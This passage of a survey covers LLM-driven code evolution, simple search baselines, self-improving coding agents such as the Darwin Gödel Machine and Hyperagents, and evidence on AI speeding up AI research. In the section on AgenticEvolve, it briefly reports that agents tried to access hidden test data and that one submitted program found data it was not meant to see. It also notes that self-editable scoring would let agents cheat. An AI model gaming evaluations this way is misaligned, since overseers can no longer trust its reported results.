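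The search found a method with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers, and it improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes. Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon showed that fractions can replace the complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refined the method further. Saving one multiplication in 49 adds up when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of blocks save about 12% of the multiplications.

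### Further results

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 math problems where the goal is to find an object with some extreme property. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were tiny. For example, the bound for a problem set by Paul Erdős fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) extended the use of AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Sometimes it turned answers for particular sizes into a formula for every size, and other AI systems then helped to prove the results. Success often depended on the people running it, since a good formulation of the problem or a mention of a relevant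 theorem could decide whether the search found a better bound or got stuck.

AlphaEvolve has been useful outside mathematics too. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also made a piece of code used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists more uses from the following year. AlphaEvolve reduced one kind of error in DNA sequencing by 30% and designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. For a problem in running power grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to shorten routes by about 10%. These results show that the method works on many kinds of code when a computer can measure speed, error or cost, but Google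 DeepMind chose which successes to list, so they don't indicate how often AlphaEvolve fails.

### Two simple baselines

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the search and how much from the model. Novikov and colleagues tested a version without evolution, which gave the model the same initial program every time, and found that this version did markedly worse on matrix multiplication and on a geometry problem. This shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not that the search needs to choose those programs carefully.

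Gideoni and colleagues tested two much simpler methods. The first samples up to 2,000 programs independently from a model and keeps the best. The second samples 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and includes them, with their scores, in the prompt for each of the next 20. It does this for ten generations, then starts again. Both methods select the final program by score, but neither favours better programs as parents.

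They compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the Gemini 2.5 family. The table also gives AlphaEvolve's results, which probably took a larger budget and more advice from experts.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Random parents |
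|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
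| Spacing of 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The method with random parents matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent programs did so on four. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that choosing parents by score gave ShinkaEvolve an advantage.

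The kissing number is the main exception to the close results. It is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The number is six for circles in a plane and 12 for balls in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record, while none of the $20 searches found one with more than 438.

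The larger budget and extra advice may explain this gap, but on such problems AlphaEvolve also gave each new program the best arrangement found so far and 1,000 seconds to improve it. Early programs made large improvements to crude arrangements, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. In both simple methods, each program built its arrangement from scratch within five minutes. The method with random parents showed the model earlier code and scores, while the other passed on nothing. If this difference matters, the gap is evidence for keeping partial results, which the searches of earlier decades mostly failed to do. Nobody has tested the effect of this difference separately from that of the budget.

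### The value of a better formulation

Gideoni and colleagues got a larger improvement by restating one of the problems. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The aim is to find a function for which both stop being negative as close to zero as possible. AlphaEvolve's evaluator accepted only functions built from the first four terms of a certain series, so the search only had to find good coefficients for those terms. All the methods improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

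Allowing eight terms, and rescaling them to avoid numerical errors, lowered the bound to 0.3482 for every method on the same $20 budget. This reformulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had. Narrowing the packing problem had the opposite effect. With the circles limited to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

Advice in the prompt also made a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes hints from experts, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. It found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. A comparison in which only one system gets expert hints can therefore be badly misleading.

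The simple methods also did well in other fields. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten coding problems that require good approximate solutions. After Gideoni and colleagues added a debugging step, the method with random parents beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten machine learning competitions.

All the systems did poorly when searching for "scaffolds", programs that organise several calls to a language model. They scored each scaffold on 30 competition questions, asked three times each, and chose ones that had done well largely by luck. Accuracy fell by more than ten points on the next year's questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better than any scaffold they found this way. Retesting the most promising scaffolds before choosing one removed most of the problem.

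A budget of $20 is small, and a longer search might benefit more from careful selection. But Gideoni and colleagues mention later work on formal proofs by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. This makes it less likely that the small budget explains the results of Gideoni and colleagues.

### What happens during a run

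Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four code evolution systems. The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems, and four on programming problems. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings, but edits that added an outside library, made the code faster or changed its overall design were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically about five rounds earlier. This share grew over time in nearly every run.

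Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard optimization method and 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. The language model seems to have contributed the useful structure early, and many of its later calls seem to have gone to work that a much cheaper method does as well.

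### Edits that return to the same structures

Models repeat themselves even more when nothing selects among their edits. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model change a small program, then change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, whatever it did. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a simple language with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left".

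They counted distinct programs and distinct structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as turning right instead of left. For comparison, they ran the same test with a standard mutation from genetic programming, which replaces a random branch of the program with a new random branch.

| Source of edits | Distinct programs in 300 steps | Distinct structures |
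|---|---|---|
| Random branch replacement | About 270 | About 143 |
| Language model, typical prompt | Fewer than 100 in 71% of chains | About 10 |

These chains used 50 differently worded prompts, and the wording had a large and unpredictable effect. The model produced an average of 1.7 structures with "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" and 140 with "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", nearly as many as random mutation produced. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

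The number and variety of programs also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Two models were tested both with and without reasoning, and both produced more variety with it. Each combination of model and prompt had only one chain, so the differences between models are less certain than the overall pattern.

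The same prior that makes the model's edits sensible also makes them repetitive. A model strongly biased toward ordinary-looking programs will find ordinary solutions quickly, but it will also keep returning to them. This is a problem for searches that rely on drifting through many equally good programs, because drift helps only if it reaches new neighbours. Random mutation lacks this bias, though most of the variety it produces is useless.

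The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The language was tiny and unfamiliar, and Gurkan and colleagues compared the programs' text, not their behaviour. In a real search, selection and examples from other programs could push the model away from its usual outputs, but the repeated lines that Pelleriti and colleagues found suggest that they do not push it far enough.

### Controlling the size of an edit

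A designer can set the step size in gradient descent but usually can't in a search over code, because the amount of text changed is a poor guide to how much the program's behaviour changes. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, trained a language model with 8 billion weights to make edits that change a program's behaviour by a small, medium or large amount on request.

Siper and colleagues worked with programs that trade on financial markets. Each program decides every hour whether to buy or sell, so the distance between two programs is easy to measure as the share of hours in which their decisions differ. To get training examples, the researchers took successful programs, damaged them step by step, and reversed the order so that each step became an improvement. They ran both programs in each pair to measure the distance, and a language model described the programs in plain English.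 Their own model learned to edit these descriptions and turn them back into code. Further training rewarded it for choosing edits whose measured effect was closest to the size requested.

The correlation between the requested and actual size of a change was 0.82 on average, compared with 0.02 for a version that was given only the words "low", "medium" and "high" and no measured distances. The model therefore had to be trained on the results of running the programs to learn how much an edit would change a program's behaviour. The trained model mostly adjusted numbers when asked for a small change, and replaced indicators, reversed decisions and restructured the code when asked for a large one.

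With 1,000 evaluations per search, the trained model found good programs faster than a hand-designed set of random edits, and slightly faster than a matching model that edited code instead of English. The benefit was less clear on later market data that the search had not used, where a version without the final stage of training did slightly better on average. Controlling the size of edits made the search more efficient at raising its score, but did not reliably produce better trading programs.

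### Agents that run their own experiments

In AlphaEvolve's basic loop, the model cannot run the edits it proposes. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of each island. The agent keeps a record of its earlier work and can write and run up to ten experiments before submitting a program for scoring. They compared this system with an otherwise identical one that could not run experiments, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

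One of their tasks was to pack items of 20 to 100 units into bins that hold 150, without knowing which items would come next. The starting program put each item into the fullest bin with room for it. In one run, an agent generated 400 practice sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps of less than 20 units, which are too small for any item. The agent then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given the room left in it.

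Suppose a 40-unit item arrives when one bin has 55 units free and another has 100. Under the original rule, the item goes in the first bin and leaves a useless gap of 15. The agent estimated that a bin with 60 units left would eventually waste only about 7 to 11, so the second bin is better. It turned this idea into a rule and tuned it on its practice sequences. Its first submission used 5.4% more bins than a theoretical minimum, down from 6.6%.

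Experiments helped with all three language models that Peng and colleagues tried. On a standard set of packing problems, the final programs averaged 2.9% to 4.1% above the minimum, compared with 5.0% to 5.6% for the two systems without experiments and 5.3% for FunSearch's rule. In five of six comparisons, the agents needed at most 20 scored programs to match OpenEvolve's result from a full run of 180 rounds. The agents also recovered the form of 11 of 12 hidden scientific equations, while the version without experiments recovered six.

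The agents received much more information than a single score provides. They could find out why a program was wasting space and choose an edit to fix it, the advantage Turing expected a human experimenter to have over natural selection. The experiments made each run several times as expensive, though still under $5, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether the other version would catch up on the same budget. Agents also tried to access the hidden test data. None succeeded in the final experiments, but in an earlier run a submitted program found data it was not supposed to see.

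### The outer loop when models reason at length

Once a model can plan, test and revise a program, it does much of the search before returning a result to the outer loop. Peng and colleagues kept the islands and the archive but did not measure how much either contributed. When their agents could not run experiments, they did no better than OpenEvolve, even though they could choose which programs to build on. Peng and colleagues also cite a study of another system, Vesper, in which using a fixed budget for longer reasoning about fewer programs worked better than generating more programs.

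The long-term goal in matrix multiplication research is to lower the exponent, which describes how quickly the work grows for very large matrices. The best exponent in 2024 was about 2.37. The reference list of *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) includes an August 2026 paper that used AlphaEvolve to improve the exponent, and an October manuscript from OpenAI that lowered it to 9/4, a very large step. Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a single prompt, without an evolving population of programs.

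The elaborate parts of code evolution therefore look increasingly unnecessary. There is little evidence that special rules for choosing parent programs help a strong model, and some evidence that the model's reasoning and experiments help a lot. Two simpler parts still matter: an evaluator, which catches mistakes the model misses in its own work, and a store of earlier results, which lets a search continue beyond what fits into one conversation. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of agents with formal verification, so the work is still checked from outside even when agents do the searching.

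The outer loop also remains useful when a model can't predict the effect of an edit by reasoning, such as how it will change the speed of code on a new chip or the performance of a gradient search from random starting points. These cases require running many versions and comparing them. But an agent can also do that, so they support extensive testing more than they support imitating natural selection.

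### Who sets the problem

People still supply the problem statement and the evaluator in nearly all of this work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a programmer who writes the instructions, provides the first version of the code and decides how to score the results. Most of the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set records came from Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to present them.

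Working out the constraints and scores that guide a search can take much longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding ones that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing its results.

Code evolution has therefore automated the work that comes after someone has turned a question into a score. The uncertainty inequality shows how much the result can depend on how that step is done. A search could in principle look for better formulations too, since 0.3482 is a better result than 0.3521 however the problem is stated. But the evaluator would then have to check any function a program proposed, rather than a short list of coefficients for a series that mathematicians had already proved suitable.

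## Searching for better learning algorithms and better searchers

AlphaEvolve improves the programs people give it, but its own search procedure stays fixed. Search procedures and learning algorithms are also programs, so another search can try to improve them. Each candidate is then either a learner, scored by how well it performs after training, or a searcher, scored by how good the programs it produces are. Researchers call the search over candidates the outer loop and the learning inside each candidate the inner loop.

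A better learning algorithm is more valuable than a better solution to a single problem, because people can reuse it on other problems. But learning algorithms take far longer to score. If training one candidate takes an hour, testing 10,000 of them takes about 14 months on one machine, and each hour of training yields a single score.

### Improvement by proof

In 2003, Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only when it could prove that the change was worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who had shown how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, code, surroundings and goal, such as the total reward it can expect over its lifetime.

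The proof searcher looks only for proofs that switching now to a particular new version of the machine will bring more expected reward than keeping the old version and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new version can differ in any respect, including how it searches for proofs. Because the comparison accounts for everything the machine might find later if it waits, the machine never makes a change that it would do better to postpone.

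Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work. Zhang and colleagues, who named the Darwin Gödel Machine after it, argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, the effect of even an obvious-sounding improvement to a coding agent, such as a tool for running tests, depends on the tasks and on the training of the underlying language model. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

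A machine could prove some improvements, such as that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. Finding proofs is also less of an obstacle than it was, because AI systems can prove much harder theorems in 2026 than they could in 2003. The axioms are the bigger problem. To prove that a new version of an agent will fix more bugs next month, the machine would need a mathematical description of next month's bugs, and nobody knows how to write one.

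### Learning algorithms from an empty program

Other outer loops test their candidates instead of proving theorems about them. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google tested whether evolution could find machine learning algorithms without starting from existing ones. Each candidate had three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction, and adjusted the memory after each training example. All three parts started out empty, and the search could fill them using about 65 mathematical operations at roughly high-school level, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices, but none that calculated a gradient.

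In each round, the search picked a few programs at random from its population, copied the best one with one mutation, and discarded the oldest program in the population. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, change what an instruction worked on, or replace a whole part with random instructions. The search scored each program by its accuracy on small tasks after training.

On data generated by a small neural network, the search rediscovered gradient descent by evolving a two-layer network trained by backpropagation. On a simplified task of telling two kinds of pictures apart, it also found several techniques that researchers had developed by hand, including adding noise to the inputs, rescaling the gradient and averaging the weights over time. The best program classified about 84% of new pictures correctly, compared with 82% for a standard two-layer network.

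Good algorithms were extremely rare. Even for trivial tasks, as few as one random program in 10^12 was acceptable. The programs were so small that one processor core could test up to about 10,000 a second, but testing 10^12 at that rate takes about three years. Evolution's advantage over random sampling grew as the tasks became harder. It succeeded because progress at the intermediate stages showed up in the score. On the picture task, evolution first found a fixed linear formula that did slightly better than guessing, then a linear formula adjusted by gradient descent, and later the extra techniques.

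AutoML-Zero shows that a search can start from nothing and reach a simple version of modern machine learning in small steps. But each task took only a fraction of a second, and Real and colleagues chose tasks on which small learning programs do well. A search for the training method of a large language model can't test 10^12 candidates, or even a thousand at full size.

### A learning rule found by gradients

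Gradients can greatly reduce the compute an outer loop needs if the learning process is smooth enough to have a slope. Suppose a learner has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and its loss is (w − 3)². One step of gradient descent with step size η moves w to 6η, so the loss after learning is (6η − 3)². The slope of this final loss with respect to η is 12(6η − 3). At η = 0.1 the slope is −28.8, so a slightly larger step size would lower the final loss. Following the slope downhill leads to η = 0.5, which takes w to 3, where the loss is zero, in one step.

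Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea to find a whole learning rule in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to get more. People had always designed the rule for these adjustments, but Oh and colleagues replaced it with a second neural network. This network takes a record of the agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets. The agent then adjusts its behaviour and predictions towards those targets.

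Some of the agent's predictions had no assigned meaning, so the rule could determine what the agent learned to predict. A population of agents played Atari games while learning with the current version of the rule. After a series of updates, the outer loop measured how well each agent was playing and backpropagated through that agent's updates to find how each weight of the rule had affected its performance.

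The rule found in this way beat every published rule on the 57 Atari games, including MuZero's, one of DeepMind's strongest earlier systems. It also beat them on the 16 games of ProcGen, a benchmark not used in the search. With no special knowledge of NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, it would have come third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams. A second rule, discovered on 103 environments instead of 57, did better on several unfamiliar tests, so a wider range of training problems produced a more general learner.

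The search needed only about as much play per game as three ordinary training runs, which is little for an outer loop. But it had to keep the intermediate results of the learning process in memory, so it could follow a rule's effect through only about 20 updates at a time. A rule whose benefits appear only after a million updates may get no credit for them. Oh and colleagues' system found a better way to learn without getting better at finding learning rules, and people designed the agents, the games and the outer loop.

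### How the Darwin Gödel Machine improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is meant to improve the searcher itself by having coding agents rewrite their own code. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that provides the model's instructions, tools and working procedure. Zhang and colleagues let the agents change only the scaffold and kept fixed the model, the tests and the procedure for choosing parent agents.

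The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The chosen parent produces a new version by examining the logs of its own test runs, proposing a feature that might have helped, and writing it into a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Zhang and colleagues repeated this 80 times on two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages).

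| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace short passages. They made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. On Polyglot, scores rose by 24 points on the tasks that guided the search but by 16.5 on the full set, so nearly a third of the apparent gain came from luck or from fitting those tasks.

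The evolved scaffold still helped when Zhang and colleagues changed the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

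In one comparison, the first agent made all the edits, so later agents could get better at coding but not at editing their successors. Scores rose early and then levelled off below those of the full system. This is fair evidence that the full system's agents got better at improving themselves. Keeping the archive also mattered, because the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents.

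A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks to test 80 candidates, whereas AutoML-Zero could test thousands a second. Such a slow search can succeed only because most of the language model's edits are sensible. The model also limits what the search can find, since no scaffold can supply an ability that the model lacks entirely.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could improve at it without getting better at changing its own code. The agents also couldn't change the step that turns test logs into a proposal for the next feature, which people had written.

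In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single Python program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, that rule favoured programs with high scores and few offspring.

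On Polyglot, the share of all tasks that hyperagents solved rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Making the improver editable therefore brought no clear advantage in coding. Zhang and colleagues then ran 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot learns a skill by reinforcement learning. The skill was walking during the search and raising the body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median test scores, where 1 is the maximum for paper review.

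| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents usually found rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the version adapted by hand often found rewards that only taught it to stand tall. But hyperagents' overall lead over that version was not statistically significant in either task. The result shows that the search can do about as well as a person who adapts the improver to a new field.

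The zero scores for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Notes kept by one hyperagent imply that about half the papers were accepted, so random guesses in the right format would score around 0.5. If so, about 0.2 of the system's gain came from better judgment and the rest from learning how to submit an answer. The versions whose median score stayed at zero had typically not learned to submit answers in the right format.

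### The transfer test

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether hyperagents had become better improvers. They took meta agents from the finished runs and gave them the new task of producing agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agents could not change themselves during the test. Each had 50 attempts, and its score, which they call improvement@50, was the test accuracy of the best grader it produced minus that of the grader it started from.

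The original meta agent had a median of 0.0, and the hyperagents had 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent, with the original task agent, gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. So the advantage came from the meta agent, which makes the improvements, even though it had never been used on mathematics. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did not have this advantage.

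The code suggests why the skill transferred. The hyperagents had added a record of every version's scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, the agent noted that version 55 rejected too many papers and version 64 was better balanced, and planned to combine them. It later found that a correction had gone too far, with version 66 accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy falling to 52%, so it rewrote its criteria. These habits are useful in any field, but they are also standard practice for human engineers, so finding them did not require inventing a new way of doing research.

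The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so improvement@50 reflects both learning the format and learning to grade. The more serious doubt is whether the gains build on each other. Zhang and colleagues' transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 after they continued improving themselves on the grading task for 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 in the same number of rounds, which was not a statistically significant difference. If gains compounded, the head start should have grown into a larger lead. Zhang and colleagues point out that progress gets harder near the top of a scale, which may have hidden some of the advantage.

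They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The tasks were fixed, and so was the outer process that scored agents and selected parents. In early experiments, hyperagents could change how parents were chosen, but letting them change the scoring would give them a direct way to cheat.

### Scaffold, training method and search procedure

These systems improved different things, and the differences affect how far the improvement can go.

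| System | What improved | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Training method | Mutations, selection and tasks |
| Discovered reinforcement learning rule | Training method | Agent design, games and outer loop |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold, including the tools used for editing | Model, proposal step, parent choice and tests |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold and the way edits are proposed | Model, parent choice and tests |

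A better scaffold gets more out of an existing model, but the gains end once the scaffold makes good use of the model's abilities. A better training method produces a better model, though neither AutoML-Zero nor Oh and colleagues' system used the learners it found to run the next search. A better search procedure makes later improvements easier to find. Lenat hoped Eurisko would achieve this, but its edits to its own control procedure always led to bugs. Hyperagents had more success, but it improved only part of its procedure, over a limited number of rounds.

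All three could improve together if AI systems helped to train their successors. A better training method would produce a better model, which would be a better researcher and might find a still better training method. No published experiment runs this full cycle, because training a leading model takes too much computing. The work of AI companies comes closest.

### What the laboratories report

In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said that AI agents control part of the laboratory's computing and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets, but that the company has not disclosed how much computing they control. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI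 self-improvement* (2026) credits Gemini's progress to self-improvement. But Schock (2026) reports in *Deepmind* that Kavukcuoglu considers recursive self-improvement still some way off and describes each generation of Gemini as a hand-built one-off. His account shows that agents now do part of the search for training methods, but not how much faster the search has become.

Measures of the agents' output are easy to misread. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in *Notes*, a series from the AI evaluation group METR, that under standard economic assumptions this implies researchers are somewhat more than twice as productive. People write more code when it takes less effort, and much of the extra code is less valuable.

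The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time, gives a narrower view of who finds improvements. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarises a METR analysis from April 2026 that classified the contributions of people and AI agents. The analysis gives several reasons for caution in interpreting the results: the record includes only successes, some of the ideas may have been in the agents' training data, and methods that help a model with 124 million weights may not help a large one.

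### A sudden fall in loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models before any reinforcement learning, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the losses use natural logarithms, so these values correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47% for the right token.

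In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven years at the earlier rate and takes about one year at the later rate. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

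The timing fits AI having begun to speed up research on training, but it also fits other explanations. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. Fixing the pretraining problem, applying the backlog of human ideas and using spare computing power would also produce a sudden drop. gw thinks this should be the default explanation, but does not claim to be certain of it.

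Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which is what a backlog would look like. He mentions doubts about the measurement, because the code sample was small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, but he thinks these are unlikely to explain the shape of the curve.

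A model's loss before reinforcement learning also reflects only part of its ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same loss still improved over time, at about half the rate of the best openly available reasoning models.

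Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived, before agents were much help with research. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI's earlier speed-up would be hard to explain. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did.

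The sharp break in OpenAI's losses does not appear in the general capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence that its pretraining improved very quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused this. Pachocki suggests that AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances in the future, perhaps as soon as 2027.

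### How to measure compounding

Measuring compounding in systems like hyperagents would require several generations of improvers. Researchers could save the improver after rounds 0, 50, 100 and 150, and give each one the same starting program, budget and unfamiliar tasks. Gains compound only if each saved improver helps produce a successor that achieves a larger gain than it did. Comparing only the first and last improvers isn't enough, because a useful addition such as a memory might raise the gain once and never again.

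For a whole laboratory, researchers use a ratio called r, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. A training method is more efficient if it needs less computing to reach a given level of performance. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, the hardware stays the same, and doubling efficiency doubles the speed of research.

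Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon becomes very slow. So r has to stay above 1 for progress to accelerate without more hardware or people.

Efficiency is hard to measure because some methods help large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one by one, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. A laboratory that keeps increasing the size of its training runs may therefore credit its new methods with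 gains that come partly from the extra computing.

Davidson proposes testing the new method at last year's scale. In his made-up example, a company's 2025 model took 10^25 operations and its 2026 model took 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 method would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new method looks about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the new method, limited to 10^25 operations, only matches the old method at 2.5 × 10^25, the gain that counts for r is 2.5. Davidson expects this correction to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months.

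The inputs are harder to measure. A company would have to count its researchers, the work of its AI agents and the computing used for experiments, and estimate how much each contributed. If agents do ten times as much work but the company can still run only the same few experiments to test their ideas, research won't go ten times as fast. OpenAI's loss curve doesn't even include the computing used to train each model. Without these figures, an observer can see that a company's methods are improving faster, but can't tell whether AI is the cause or whether r is above 1.

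## What biological evolution shows, and what repeating it would cost

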